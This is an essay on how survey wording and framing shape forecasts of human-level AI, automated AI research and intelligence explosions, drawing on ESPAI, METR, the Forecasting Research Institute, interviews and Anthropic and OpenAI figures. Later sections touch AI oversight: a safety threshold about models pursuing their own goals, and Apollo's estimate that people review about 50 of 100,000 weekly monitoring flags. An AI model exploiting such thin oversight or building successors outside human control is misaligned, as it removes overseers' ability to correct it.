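Forecasts depend heavily on who answers. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports a survey of 2,000 Americans who read almost the same "almost all tasks" definition as the new respondents in 2019. The public's combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2060 for researchers. GovAI doubts that definitions explain why the public gives earlier dates than experts, and cites a pilot that it describes as using the 2016 ESPAI definition. However, the pilot wording it prints is different and asks about systems with "the intelligence of an average human being". The comparison with the 2019 researchers is better evidence because the definitions are nearly the same and the dates are still 34 years apart.

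Among people who named years, the median wait was 40 years for every task in 2016 but 50 years for 99% of tasks in 2018. The 2018 requirement was easier in every respect, since it allowed exceptions, ignored cost and required only the level of a typical human. The 2018 sample also included the HLAI attendees, who gave unusually early dates. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison doesn't show how any individual interpreted the wording, but it suggests that many respondents who read "every task" do not try to identify the hardest one.

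Whether respondents see one share or several may explain why the share affects forecasts in one survey but has little visible effect in others. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee described an experiment with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. The number of entries meant little without a comparison. Similarly, "more than 90%" may mean little to someone who never sees 99%, and who may instead forecast when human-level AI will arrive. The 2018 respondents saw 50%, 90% and 99% in turn. Nobody has tested this explanation on AI forecasts, but a survey could easily do so by randomly assigning some groups to see one share each and another group to see all three.

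### Definition or framing

The gap between 90% and 99% in the 2018 survey is a definition difference. Machines that can do 99% of tasks can also do 90% of them, but not the other way round, so a consistent respondent must give

date for 90% ≤ date for 99% ≤ date for every task

The 25 years between the first two dates are a forecast of how long the next 9% of tasks will take.

Neither survey tested for a framing effect by asking one group when machines will be able to do 90% of tasks and another when only 10% of tasks will remain that machines can't do.

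### Most of AI research and all of it

In the ten-task example, "machines can do most AI research" becomes true in 2031, when they can do six of the ten tasks, and "machines can do AI research fully" becomes true in 2060. One person could hold both views. Company statements are often about partial automation, while ESPAI's AI-researcher question is about the whole job, so a reader needs to know what share of the tasks each date refers to before treating two dates as a disagreement.

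AI research accounts for far less than 1% of the tasks that people do for pay, so machines could do 90% or even 99% of all tasks without being able to do any AI research. AI research could also be among the first jobs automated. The 2018 and 2019 dates, which are for a share of all tasks, are therefore not forecasts of automated AI research.

A more recent definition avoids this problem by applying the share within each occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must therefore be able to do most of an AI researcher's job. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost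 of human labour. Assuming that most panellists come to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert expects them to do so in 2050. For the job of AI researcher, this definition is looser than ESPAI's question on share and cost but stricter on quality, so either milestone could come first.

Even within one occupation, 90% of the tasks may not be 90% of the work. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks, and one of them, noticing when a field is measuring the wrong thing, takes a quarter of the hours. If machines can do the other nine in 2040 but can't do this one until 2060, they can do 90% of the tasks in 2040 but only 75% of the hours, and they don't reach 90% of the hours until 2060.

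## Questions about how fast AI progresses once AI does the research

Two researchers can give the same date for automated AI research but disagree about how fast AI will improve afterward. One may expect machines to make decades of progress in a few years, while the other may expect progress to continue much as before because experiments still take time and chips still cost money. Several surveys include questions about this, and wording affects the answers as much as it affects the dates.

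### An argument and two forecasts

AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents in three ways about an "intelligence explosion" after machines reach the all-tasks milestone, when they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In one question, respondents say how likely they think it is that an argument made by "some people" is "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years.

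In the other two questions, respondents forecast how likely it is that global technological progress will be dramatically faster, and that AI will be vastly better than humans in all professions, within 2 years and within 30 years of the milestone.

| What respondents judged | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | Even chance (41–60%) | Even chance (41–60%) |
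| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans in all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave "substantial credence to the possibility". Someone could quote only the first row and report that researchers are evenly split on an intelligence explosion, or quote only the two-year forecasts and report that they think one is unlikely.

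The answers are compatible because accepting an argument is different from forecasting an event. The argument in the survey contains the word "could", so a respondent can accept it while expecting something to prevent the acceleration. A respondent can also call the argument "broadly correct" because they accept the feedback loop, but doubt that progress would become ten times faster or that this would take less than five years.

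The time limits differ as well. The two-year and thirty-year medians for faster progress can be used to estimate a five-year figure. If the chance per year stays the same between those two points, the probability of a dramatic speed-up within five years is

1 − 0.8 · (0.2/0.8)^(3/28) ≈ 31%

So the longer period raises the forecast from 20% to about 31%, which is still below the 41–60% band for the argument. The argument's looser wording probably explains some of the remaining gap. The different starting points may also matter, because AI systems could do nearly all research and development before they can do every task.

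The two-year figures are low, but they are higher than they would be if respondents had assumed the same chance every year after the milestone. A constant chance per year that adds up to 80% over 30 years would give only 10% in the first two years, while the median respondent gave 20%. For AI that is vastly better in all professions, a constant chance would give 6% instead of 10%.

None of these figures is the probability of an intelligence explosion by a particular year. For that, the forecast must be combined with a date for the milestone. In 2023, respondents gave the all-tasks milestone a 50% chance by 2047. If the 20% applies whenever the milestone arrives, the chance that machines reach it by 2047 and that technological progress takes off within two years of that is

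0.5 · 0.2 = 10%

This figure is rough because it multiplies a median by a probability from an average curve. But it shows how a researcher can give the argument even odds and still put only a 10% chance on a rapid take-off by mid-century.

The same calculation can be used to check the all-jobs forecast. A 50% chance of the milestone by 2047, followed by a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI in all professions within 30 years, gives at least a 30% chance of such AI by 2077. Machines that are vastly better than people in every profession could presumably do every job, so the all-jobs probability for 2077 should be at least as high. A straight line between the published all-jobs figures gives about 30%, which roughly meets that minimum. The long delay that respondents expect before all jobs become automatable therefore seems less out of line with their other answers than it did when compared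 with the all-tasks date. The median respondent also leaves a 40% chance that machines will still not be vastly better than people in all professions 30 years after surpassing them at every task.

Between 2016 and 2023 the all-tasks date moved 14 years earlier, while only one of the five medians changed. Perhaps researchers changed their minds about when the milestone will come but not about what follows it. The medians are also imprecise, because the middle band for the argument is 20 points wide and many people could change their answers without moving the median out of it.

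### Six years of progress in two

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked about an event with a deadline instead of the general argument. The respondents were 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

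METR measured progress in "effective compute". The increase in effective compute from an older model to a newer one is the factor by which a team would have to increase its computing power to match the newer model using only the algorithms available when the older one was developed. The team is assumed to have about three months to adapt those algorithms to a larger computer. For example, if the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute increased by a factor of 2 · 2 = 4.

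"Three times faster" on this scale means cubing the yearly growth factor rather than tripling it, because the increases multiply. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g*⁶ in six years. To grow that much in two years, it has to grow by *g*³ each year. If *g* were 10, a number chosen only for illustration, the faster pace would be a factor of 1,000 each year, not 30.

It is also hard to say when two very different models perform equally well. Older studies compared how well models predict text, but METR considered that measure unsuitable because it misses improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as better reasoning. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. The event is more precise than "an order of magnitude faster", but deciding whether it had happened would still require judgement.

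The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The introduction to METR's report describes the question as the chance of a speed-up if AI matches top human researchers by 2027, but the question that produced these figures had no such condition. The answers therefore combine the chance that AI gets good enough at research in time with the chance that this makes progress much faster. Someone who was sure that automated research would make progress much faster, but expected this to happen in 2035, should have answered close to 0%.

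A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027, about 16 months after METR published the results. If AI progressed at the old pace throughout 2027, it would have to make five years' worth of progress in 2028 to meet the deadline.

METR also asked for forecasts assuming that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, so METR concluded that such a win would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

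Nearly all of that convergence came from the superforecasters. The experts' answers may have barely changed because they already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or because they thought that success would reveal little about the speed of progress. A probability rule shows how different these cases are. If *A* is the acceleration and *C* is success at the projects, then

P(*A*) ≥ P(*A* given *C*) · P(*C*)

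Someone who gave both of the superforecasters' median answers could put the chance of success at no more than 8/18, or 44%. With the experts' medians, they could put it as high as 98%, or far lower. The two medians in each group may come from different people, so the calculation only shows how the numbers could be interpreted.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought it would be very informative if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day, because many already expected this by 2027. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts' forecasts therefore differed greatly between a condition about projects and a condition about replacing people, similar to the difference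 in ESPAI between research tasks and the job of AI researcher.

The respondents also seem to have interpreted a threefold acceleration differently. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. METR then asked about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within one year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap.

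With only 8 experts, the median lies between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person can move it noticeably. METR acknowledges that the experts do not represent AI experts in general and that some participants interpreted the definitions differently. The half-point change among the experts is therefore weak evidence at best.

METR has since tried to measure the pace at one company, Anthropic, in a report published on 5 November 2026 and described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI development was already, "very roughly", twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion objected that the report "is missing too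 much".

Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace gives four years' worth of progress in two years, and the pilot's event requires six years' worth in that time. The measures also differ, since METR measured the pace at Anthropic by scores on well-specified tests, while the pilot's event covers AI as a whole and is measured by effective compute. Still, a doubling at one leading company would be a substantial part of an acceleration that the median superforecaster had given an 8% chance the year before.

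### Slow, moderate or rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. In its first round, in summer 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI can automate basic research tasks and write good literature reviews, but nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories.

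The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), a critic objected to both the scenarios and the percentages.

The critic thought the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, match a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and make songs as good as a major label's. Some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. The systems must also be reliable and cost no more than a human professional. The critic called this AGI or nearly AGI, and worried that labelling it "slow" would anchor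 panellists to fast progress, because they could not choose a future in which AI more or less stagnates.

One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied in the comments that panellists chose the scenario that "best" matched their expectations, so anyone who expected less progress could still pick the slow one. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some people had said AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critic answered that the word "best" does not prevent anchoring, and that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording without trying a second version.

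The critic has the better argument about anchoring. Stagnation was also a reasonable option to include. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used the institute's work for the scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report*. They consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, and also that it will accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The report's author says the institute is testing for framing effects within the panel, which should eventually show how much the missing option matters.

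The slow scenario looks fast for household robots but less so for software. The critic pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect comparable robots until mid-2032. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Such a model might well manage half of the eight-hour freelance jobs, though benchmark tasks usually come with clearer instructions than freelance work.

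This mixture also makes the scenarios hard to use as forecasts of automated research. The institute told panellists to decide which scenario fits best overall, so a panellist who expects AI to do years of research in days, but expects poor novels and clumsy robots, has to weigh all three. The 23% is therefore not a forecast of the speed of research, even though research is part of the rapid scenario.

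The critic's other objection concerns what the 23% measures. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and then presented the predicted share as a probability. Suppose a panellist sees an 80% chance of a moderate future, in which 10% of the panel would choose "rapid" anyway, and a 20% chance of a rapid future, in which 90% would choose it. The average share is

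0.8 · 10% + 0.2 · 90% = 26%

The probability of the rapid future is 20%. A panellist asked for a share could sensibly give the most likely share, 10%, or the average share, 26%, and neither equals that probability. The average share equals the probability only if the panel's vote would be unanimous in each future.

The report's author defended the method as a known way to reward good forecasts when no outside fact settles the question, but agreed that the report should use the phrase "best matching" and explain the approach. In December 2025 the institute went further and reworded the report. The figure is still 23%, but it is now described as the share of panellists who the average expert thinks will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The critic partly credits the change to the blogger titotal, who published a detailed explanation of the error.

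### When a majority has to agree

The institute later devoted a round of the panel to AI research and development. In the spring of 2026 it also asked when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Such tasks are only part of AI research, but a benchmark can settle the question without a vote. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030, and predicted that AI would reach the same success rate on tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the Mythos preview raised it to 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

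The same survey's AGI question also relied on the panel's opinion, but it avoided the problem with shares. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Since a majority either agrees or doesn't, the answers are real probabilities. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

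Assuming that most of the panel will agree at some point this century makes the forecast date earlier. If one person had given these answers, the chance of a majority agreeing by 2050 without that assumption would be 0.8 · 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which happens around 2057, assuming linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore gives a date about seven years too early and omits the one-in-five chance that most of the panel does not agree this century.

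If panellists disagree about what counts, a majority could also form years after the first system meets the definition. If they are too easily impressed, it could form before any system does. The system must be commercially available too, so a model that a company uses only for its own research would not count. ESPAI's questions have no such requirement.

The institute's summary gives two standards for AGI. In the main text, the system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. A footnote defines the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The footnote's standard is much harder to meet, so a reader who saw only the footnote would think the 2050 date referred to a more capable system than the main text describes.

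### What counts as self-improvement

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 27 of them (26.2%) said that recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. The respondents had published or contributed to AI papers, including unreviewed ones. The sample is too small and mixed to represent the field.

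Cybernews defined recursive self-improvement as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. A model that writes some of its successor's code "contributes" to it, and respondents can disagree widely about how much human intervention is "little". Someone could reasonably say that recursive self-improvement already exists while expecting people to direct AI research for decades. The argument in ESPAI requires much more automation, because the feedback loop begins only once AI systems do nearly all research and development.

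Press reports have made the claim even less precise. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that a quarter of the researchers consider recursive self-improvement "already possible", while Playtech reports that they say it exists. A researcher who thinks a company could set up such a process today, but that none has, would agree with Alliancy's version and reject Playtech's.

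## What people at AI companies are asked and what they expect

People at the companies building the most capable AI models often expect automated AI research within a few years. Their dates usually come from interviews, internal questionnaires, newsletters and company goals rather than a survey like ESPAI, and the wording for what AI will take over differs between sources. For some of the best-known dates, a company or an executive chose both the event and the year instead of answering a question.

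### Interviews with no question about dates

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier AI company (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

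Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) took part, which is close to ESPAI's response rate. But ESPAI invites everyone who published at certain venues, whatever they work on, whereas Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, so the sample includes sceptics, but probably few researchers who find the subject too far-fetched to spend an hour on.

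Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions. After a question about the participant's own work, interviewers asked, "How do you expect AI to accelerate AI R&D in the coming years?" This wording assumes that AI will accelerate it. Later questions covered what automated research would look like, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release the systems, and how worried participants were. None of the 14 questions was about a year or a probability, so the disagreement about timelines reported in the abstract must come from what participants volunteered or said in reply to follow-up questions.

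The definitions were also loose. Participants discussed AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Field and colleagues started with a stricter definition, under which the systems can replace any remote research worker at a leading company, but loosened it to avoid leading participants towards one scenario. Under the looser version, a good coding assistant from 2025 arguably already qualified.

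The paper defines an intelligence explosion in two ways. In the main text, the process results in "exponential growth in AI capabilities", while the interview script has "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". Exponential growth only means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period. By METR's estimates, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete was already growing this way. A participant could therefore expect an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second.

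One of the few dates mentioned came from a researcher at a frontier company who planned around METR's trend, assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. The researcher guessed that reaching 40-hour tasks would take another five doublings, or 20 months, which points to the spring of 2027. This date is for AI completing a week's work on a defined task, and nobody gave it as a date for automating the job of researcher.

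One PhD student's views could sound sceptical or enthusiastic depending on which milestone someone quotes. The student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change how the whole field works, but seemed to expect AI to find much more efficient ways of pre-training models, the first and most expensive stage of training, within a year or two.

### The split between companies and universities

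Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided and more sceptical about explosive growth, and several thought automation would take conceptual breakthroughs. People who had left frontier companies held mixed views.

The split has exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change and rejected the idea that somebody would suddenly get self-improvement to work.

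With seven company researchers and nine academics, chance could produce a fairly large gap. In an invented example, six of the seven company researchers see a clear path, compared with four of the nine academics. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in eight.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI and their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher thought people inside had become more confident after watching earlier predictions of obstacles fail. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. These reasons could all be true, and 25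 interviews cannot show how much each contributes.

Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having or choosing research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. ESPAI respondents similarly gave early dates for assigned research tasks and a late date for the job of AI researcher.

The number of participants who held each view is less clear. The first author alone decided which themes to count, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants into positions for the paper's charts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to reserve their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use. In the results section, only half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected this, and another six gave qualified answers. In one passage, all but one participant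 accepted that AI could improve itself, while in another, two dismissed the idea. Such differences are normal when hour-long conversations are sorted into categories, but they are a reason not to treat these counts like survey percentages.

### Could this model replace a junior colleague?

Anthropic asks its own staff about something much narrower. Its safety policy sets a threshold for models that could do all the work of one of its junior researchers who works entirely remotely. If a model crosses that threshold, the company must explain in detail how it has dealt with the risk that the model pursues goals of its own.

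Anthropic used to rule this out with automated tests. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, its models had roughly reached the score limits it had set, so it relied more on employees' judgement. It published the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models and describe how the company tested them.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 18 | 16 |
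| What they judged | Whether the model could "completely automate a junior ML researcher" | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it |
| Published result | None thought it crossed the threshold | None thought it crossed the threshold |
| Complications | Two called it a nearly complete replacement, with caveats | Five first gave a different answer, and one of them never answered the question directly |

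For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited participants mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool, Claude Code, the most. Participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, took notes, and estimated how much it increased their productivity. Many found that it did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a human employee's understanding of the overall goal.

The company had decided in advance that the model did not cross the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was below a factor of three. Eight of the 18 participants could therefore have said yes, and the first condition would still have been met. The median improvement was 100%, or twice the output, which met the second condition. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output, so the second condition would have failed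 if the company had used the mean.

The survey for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, shows more clearly how wording can affect such answers. Anthropic did not publish the questionnaire, but parts of it appear in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that the result would help to rule in or out, and explained this purpose to employees in the first sentence. The main question was in a table of junior researcher capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who read this knew which answer the company expected.

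The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which eleven of the 16 people chose. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Four of them ended up below 50%. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the fifth person's missing answer as a negative one. The correct count was 15 people below 50% and one who did not say.

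Anthropic may well have been right that some of the five had misread the question, but it followed up only with people whose answers suggested a more capable model. Some of the other eleven may also have misread it, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, and nobody checked. The corrections could therefore only move the result toward a less capable model. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, though it warned that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

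The lowest option also covers a wide range of opinion. Suppose the question had been about AI in general and the monthly chance stayed constant. For an employee who saw a 40% chance within three months, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about four months. For one who saw a 1% chance within three months, it would take about 17 years. Both would tick the same box, so their answers wouldn't show the year by which either saw a 50% chance. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

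The question was about a single model, Opus 4.6, which makes it even less useful as a forecast. An employee could be sure that Opus 4.6 would not replace a junior colleague by May 2026 and still expect its successor to do so by the end of the year. The answer also depended on the model's scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and organise long pieces of work. According to Anthropic, some participants thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

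METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the finding is a reason to be careful with the productivity figures for Opus 4.5.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of such automation. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review but did not remove anything from it.

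### Interns, researchers and successors

OpenAI has set target dates for two milestones, an "automated research intern" and an automated AI researcher. In *Research Acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first. It aims to reach the second by March 2028.

OpenAI uses a job title, "intern," but defines it by tasks. The system has to carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people continue to set the research priorities. Human help is part of this arrangement, and Help Net Security, a news site, reported that the agents had still needed a person to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

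OpenAI's "intern" and Anthropic's "entry-level researcher" measure different things, though they sound like adjacent levels on the same scale. Anthropic says its threshold requires robust competence over long periods, not just the ability to do most of a junior researcher's short tasks. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition and fall well short of Anthropic's.

The description of the second milestone is less detailed. When OpenAI announced both goals in October 2025, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described the automated researcher as a system that can complete larger research projects on its own. This description doesn't specify who chooses the projects or whether the system must cost less than a human researcher.

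Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given odds for a more demanding milestone, an AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement. In May 2026 he put the chance at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to the technology site The Decoder. Unlike a goal, these probabilities can be plotted on the same kind of curve as a survey answer. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year and the probability rises evenly during 2028, his odds imply a 50% chance by around the end of August 2028.

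Clark's event covers the whole process of making a new model, so it leaves nothing for people to do. But he set no limit on cost, and the new model might be only slightly better than the one that built it. A company could in principle reach this milestone with a system too expensive to justify replacing its researchers.

### A scale for who leads the work

Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its research AI already does, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, explain the levels in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). At AL3, "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", AI does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise,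 correct its course and approve the result.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part the company measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so these figures depend on Claude's judgement as well as its abilities.

Two measurements, 1% in February and 26% in August, are too few to show how the share that Claude leads will grow, or whether progress will stall on the parts that are hardest to hand over. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in about February 2028. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve instead. If the odds (the share that Claude leads, divided by the rest) keep growing by the same factor as between February and August, the share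 will already be about 92% in February 2027.

Even at 100%, people would still supervise and approve everything. Reaching that level would not be the event Clark gave odds for, and Anthropic might still need its researchers. Pistillo and colleagues blur this distinction in their summary when they interpret the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment, to AI. Later in the paper, they write that people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, as the definition of "AI leads" also suggests.

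Their concern that supervision may be thin has better support. They calculate from Anthropic's figures that its monitoring system flags around 100,000 records of AI activity each week and that people look at about 50 of these, which is at most about one in a million of all records. These figures cover only safety monitoring, not the ordinary checks by the researcher who requested the work.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code being added to the company's codebase, and OpenAI reported 5.7 working days of AI effort for every working day of a human researcher. Anthropic's figure covers only one activity within research. OpenAI's measures how long AI agents work rather than how much they achieve, so a week spent on a dead end raises the total as much as a week that produces a discovery.

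On 2 November, Anthropic also stated that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The statement is in a filing that companies must make with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before they sell shares to the public. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors in such filings about things that may happen, so "soon" is hard to turn into a date or a probability.

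### The wordings side by side

| Who | Event | Unit | What people still do | Standard of comparison | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees | A given model fully automates an entry-level researcher's work | One junior job | All more senior work | An entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Judgement about one model |
| Interviewed company researcher | AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time | Task | Choose and define the tasks | Time that a skilled person needs | Extrapolation: about spring 2027 |
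| OpenAI | "Automated research intern" | Tasks of a few days | Set priorities and direct the work | Time that a skilled researcher needs | Target, declared reached in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Larger projects | Perhaps choose the projects | A human researcher, judging by the name | Target: March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its own successor | Whole process | Nothing | None beyond producing a successor | Probability: about 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
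| Anthropic | Claude "leads" research work | Share of the company's research | Supervise, correct and approve | Degree of human involvement | Measurement: 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI dramatically accelerates progress | Pace of the whole process | Possibly a great deal | An earlier pace of progress | Warning without a date |

None of these is ESPAI's question about the job of AI researcher, and only Clark's gives a probability for a date.

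### Why a target is not a 50% year

A company that sets a target commits itself to trying, but it may put its chance of success well above or below one half. Its target year therefore can't be read as a 50% year, which expresses a belief about likelihood. In 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals for the intern and the researcher, he warned that the company might fail completely but did not say how likely that was.

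Ambitious targets can be useful even if a company expects to miss them. They help it to recruit, to raise money, and to decide which projects come first. A careful planner may also have good reason to prepare for an early date. Suppose a company needs computers and staff in place when the system arrives. Each month of being ready too early costs it an amount *a*, and each month of being ready too late costs *b*. If *F*(*T*) is the probability that the system arrives by date *T*, the expected cost is lowest when

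*F*(*T*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If preparing too late is four times as bad as preparing too early, the best date to prepare for is the one by which the company sees a 20% chance of success. The date with a 50% chance is best only if both mistakes are equally bad.

A target also depends on what the company decides to do. OpenAI can improve its chances of meeting its own date by moving people and computing power to the project, or it can hold the system back for safety reasons after it has become feasible. Survey respondents have no such influence over the outcomes they forecast. OpenAI also wrote the definition of the intern milestone, made the measurements and judged the result itself before declaring the milestone reached.

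Targets can easily turn into forecasts when other people cite them. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to complete the handover of AI research between 2027 and 2028, by which they mean that no person will direct, carry out, review or authorise any of it. They cite two sources, the newsletter with Clark's odds and OpenAI's post about its goals. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 could still leave people in charge of reviewing and authorising its work. Clark's odds are for a process without people, but they are one person's opinion and leave about a 40% chance that it will not have happened by the end of 2028.

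## Comparing a surveyed researcher's date with a lab insider's

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the 2024 ESPAI, surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042. The 14 years between these dates are not a direct measure of how much people inside and outside the leading companies disagree, because the two statements also differ in the event, the probability behind the year, the answer format, the assumed conditions and when they were made. Correcting for these differences can make the gap smaller or larger.

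### Five corrections

For 2024, Portfolio gives only the 50% years, so several of the corrections use proportions from the 2023 survey. These corrections show the direction and rough size of each mismatch, but they don't give exact dates.

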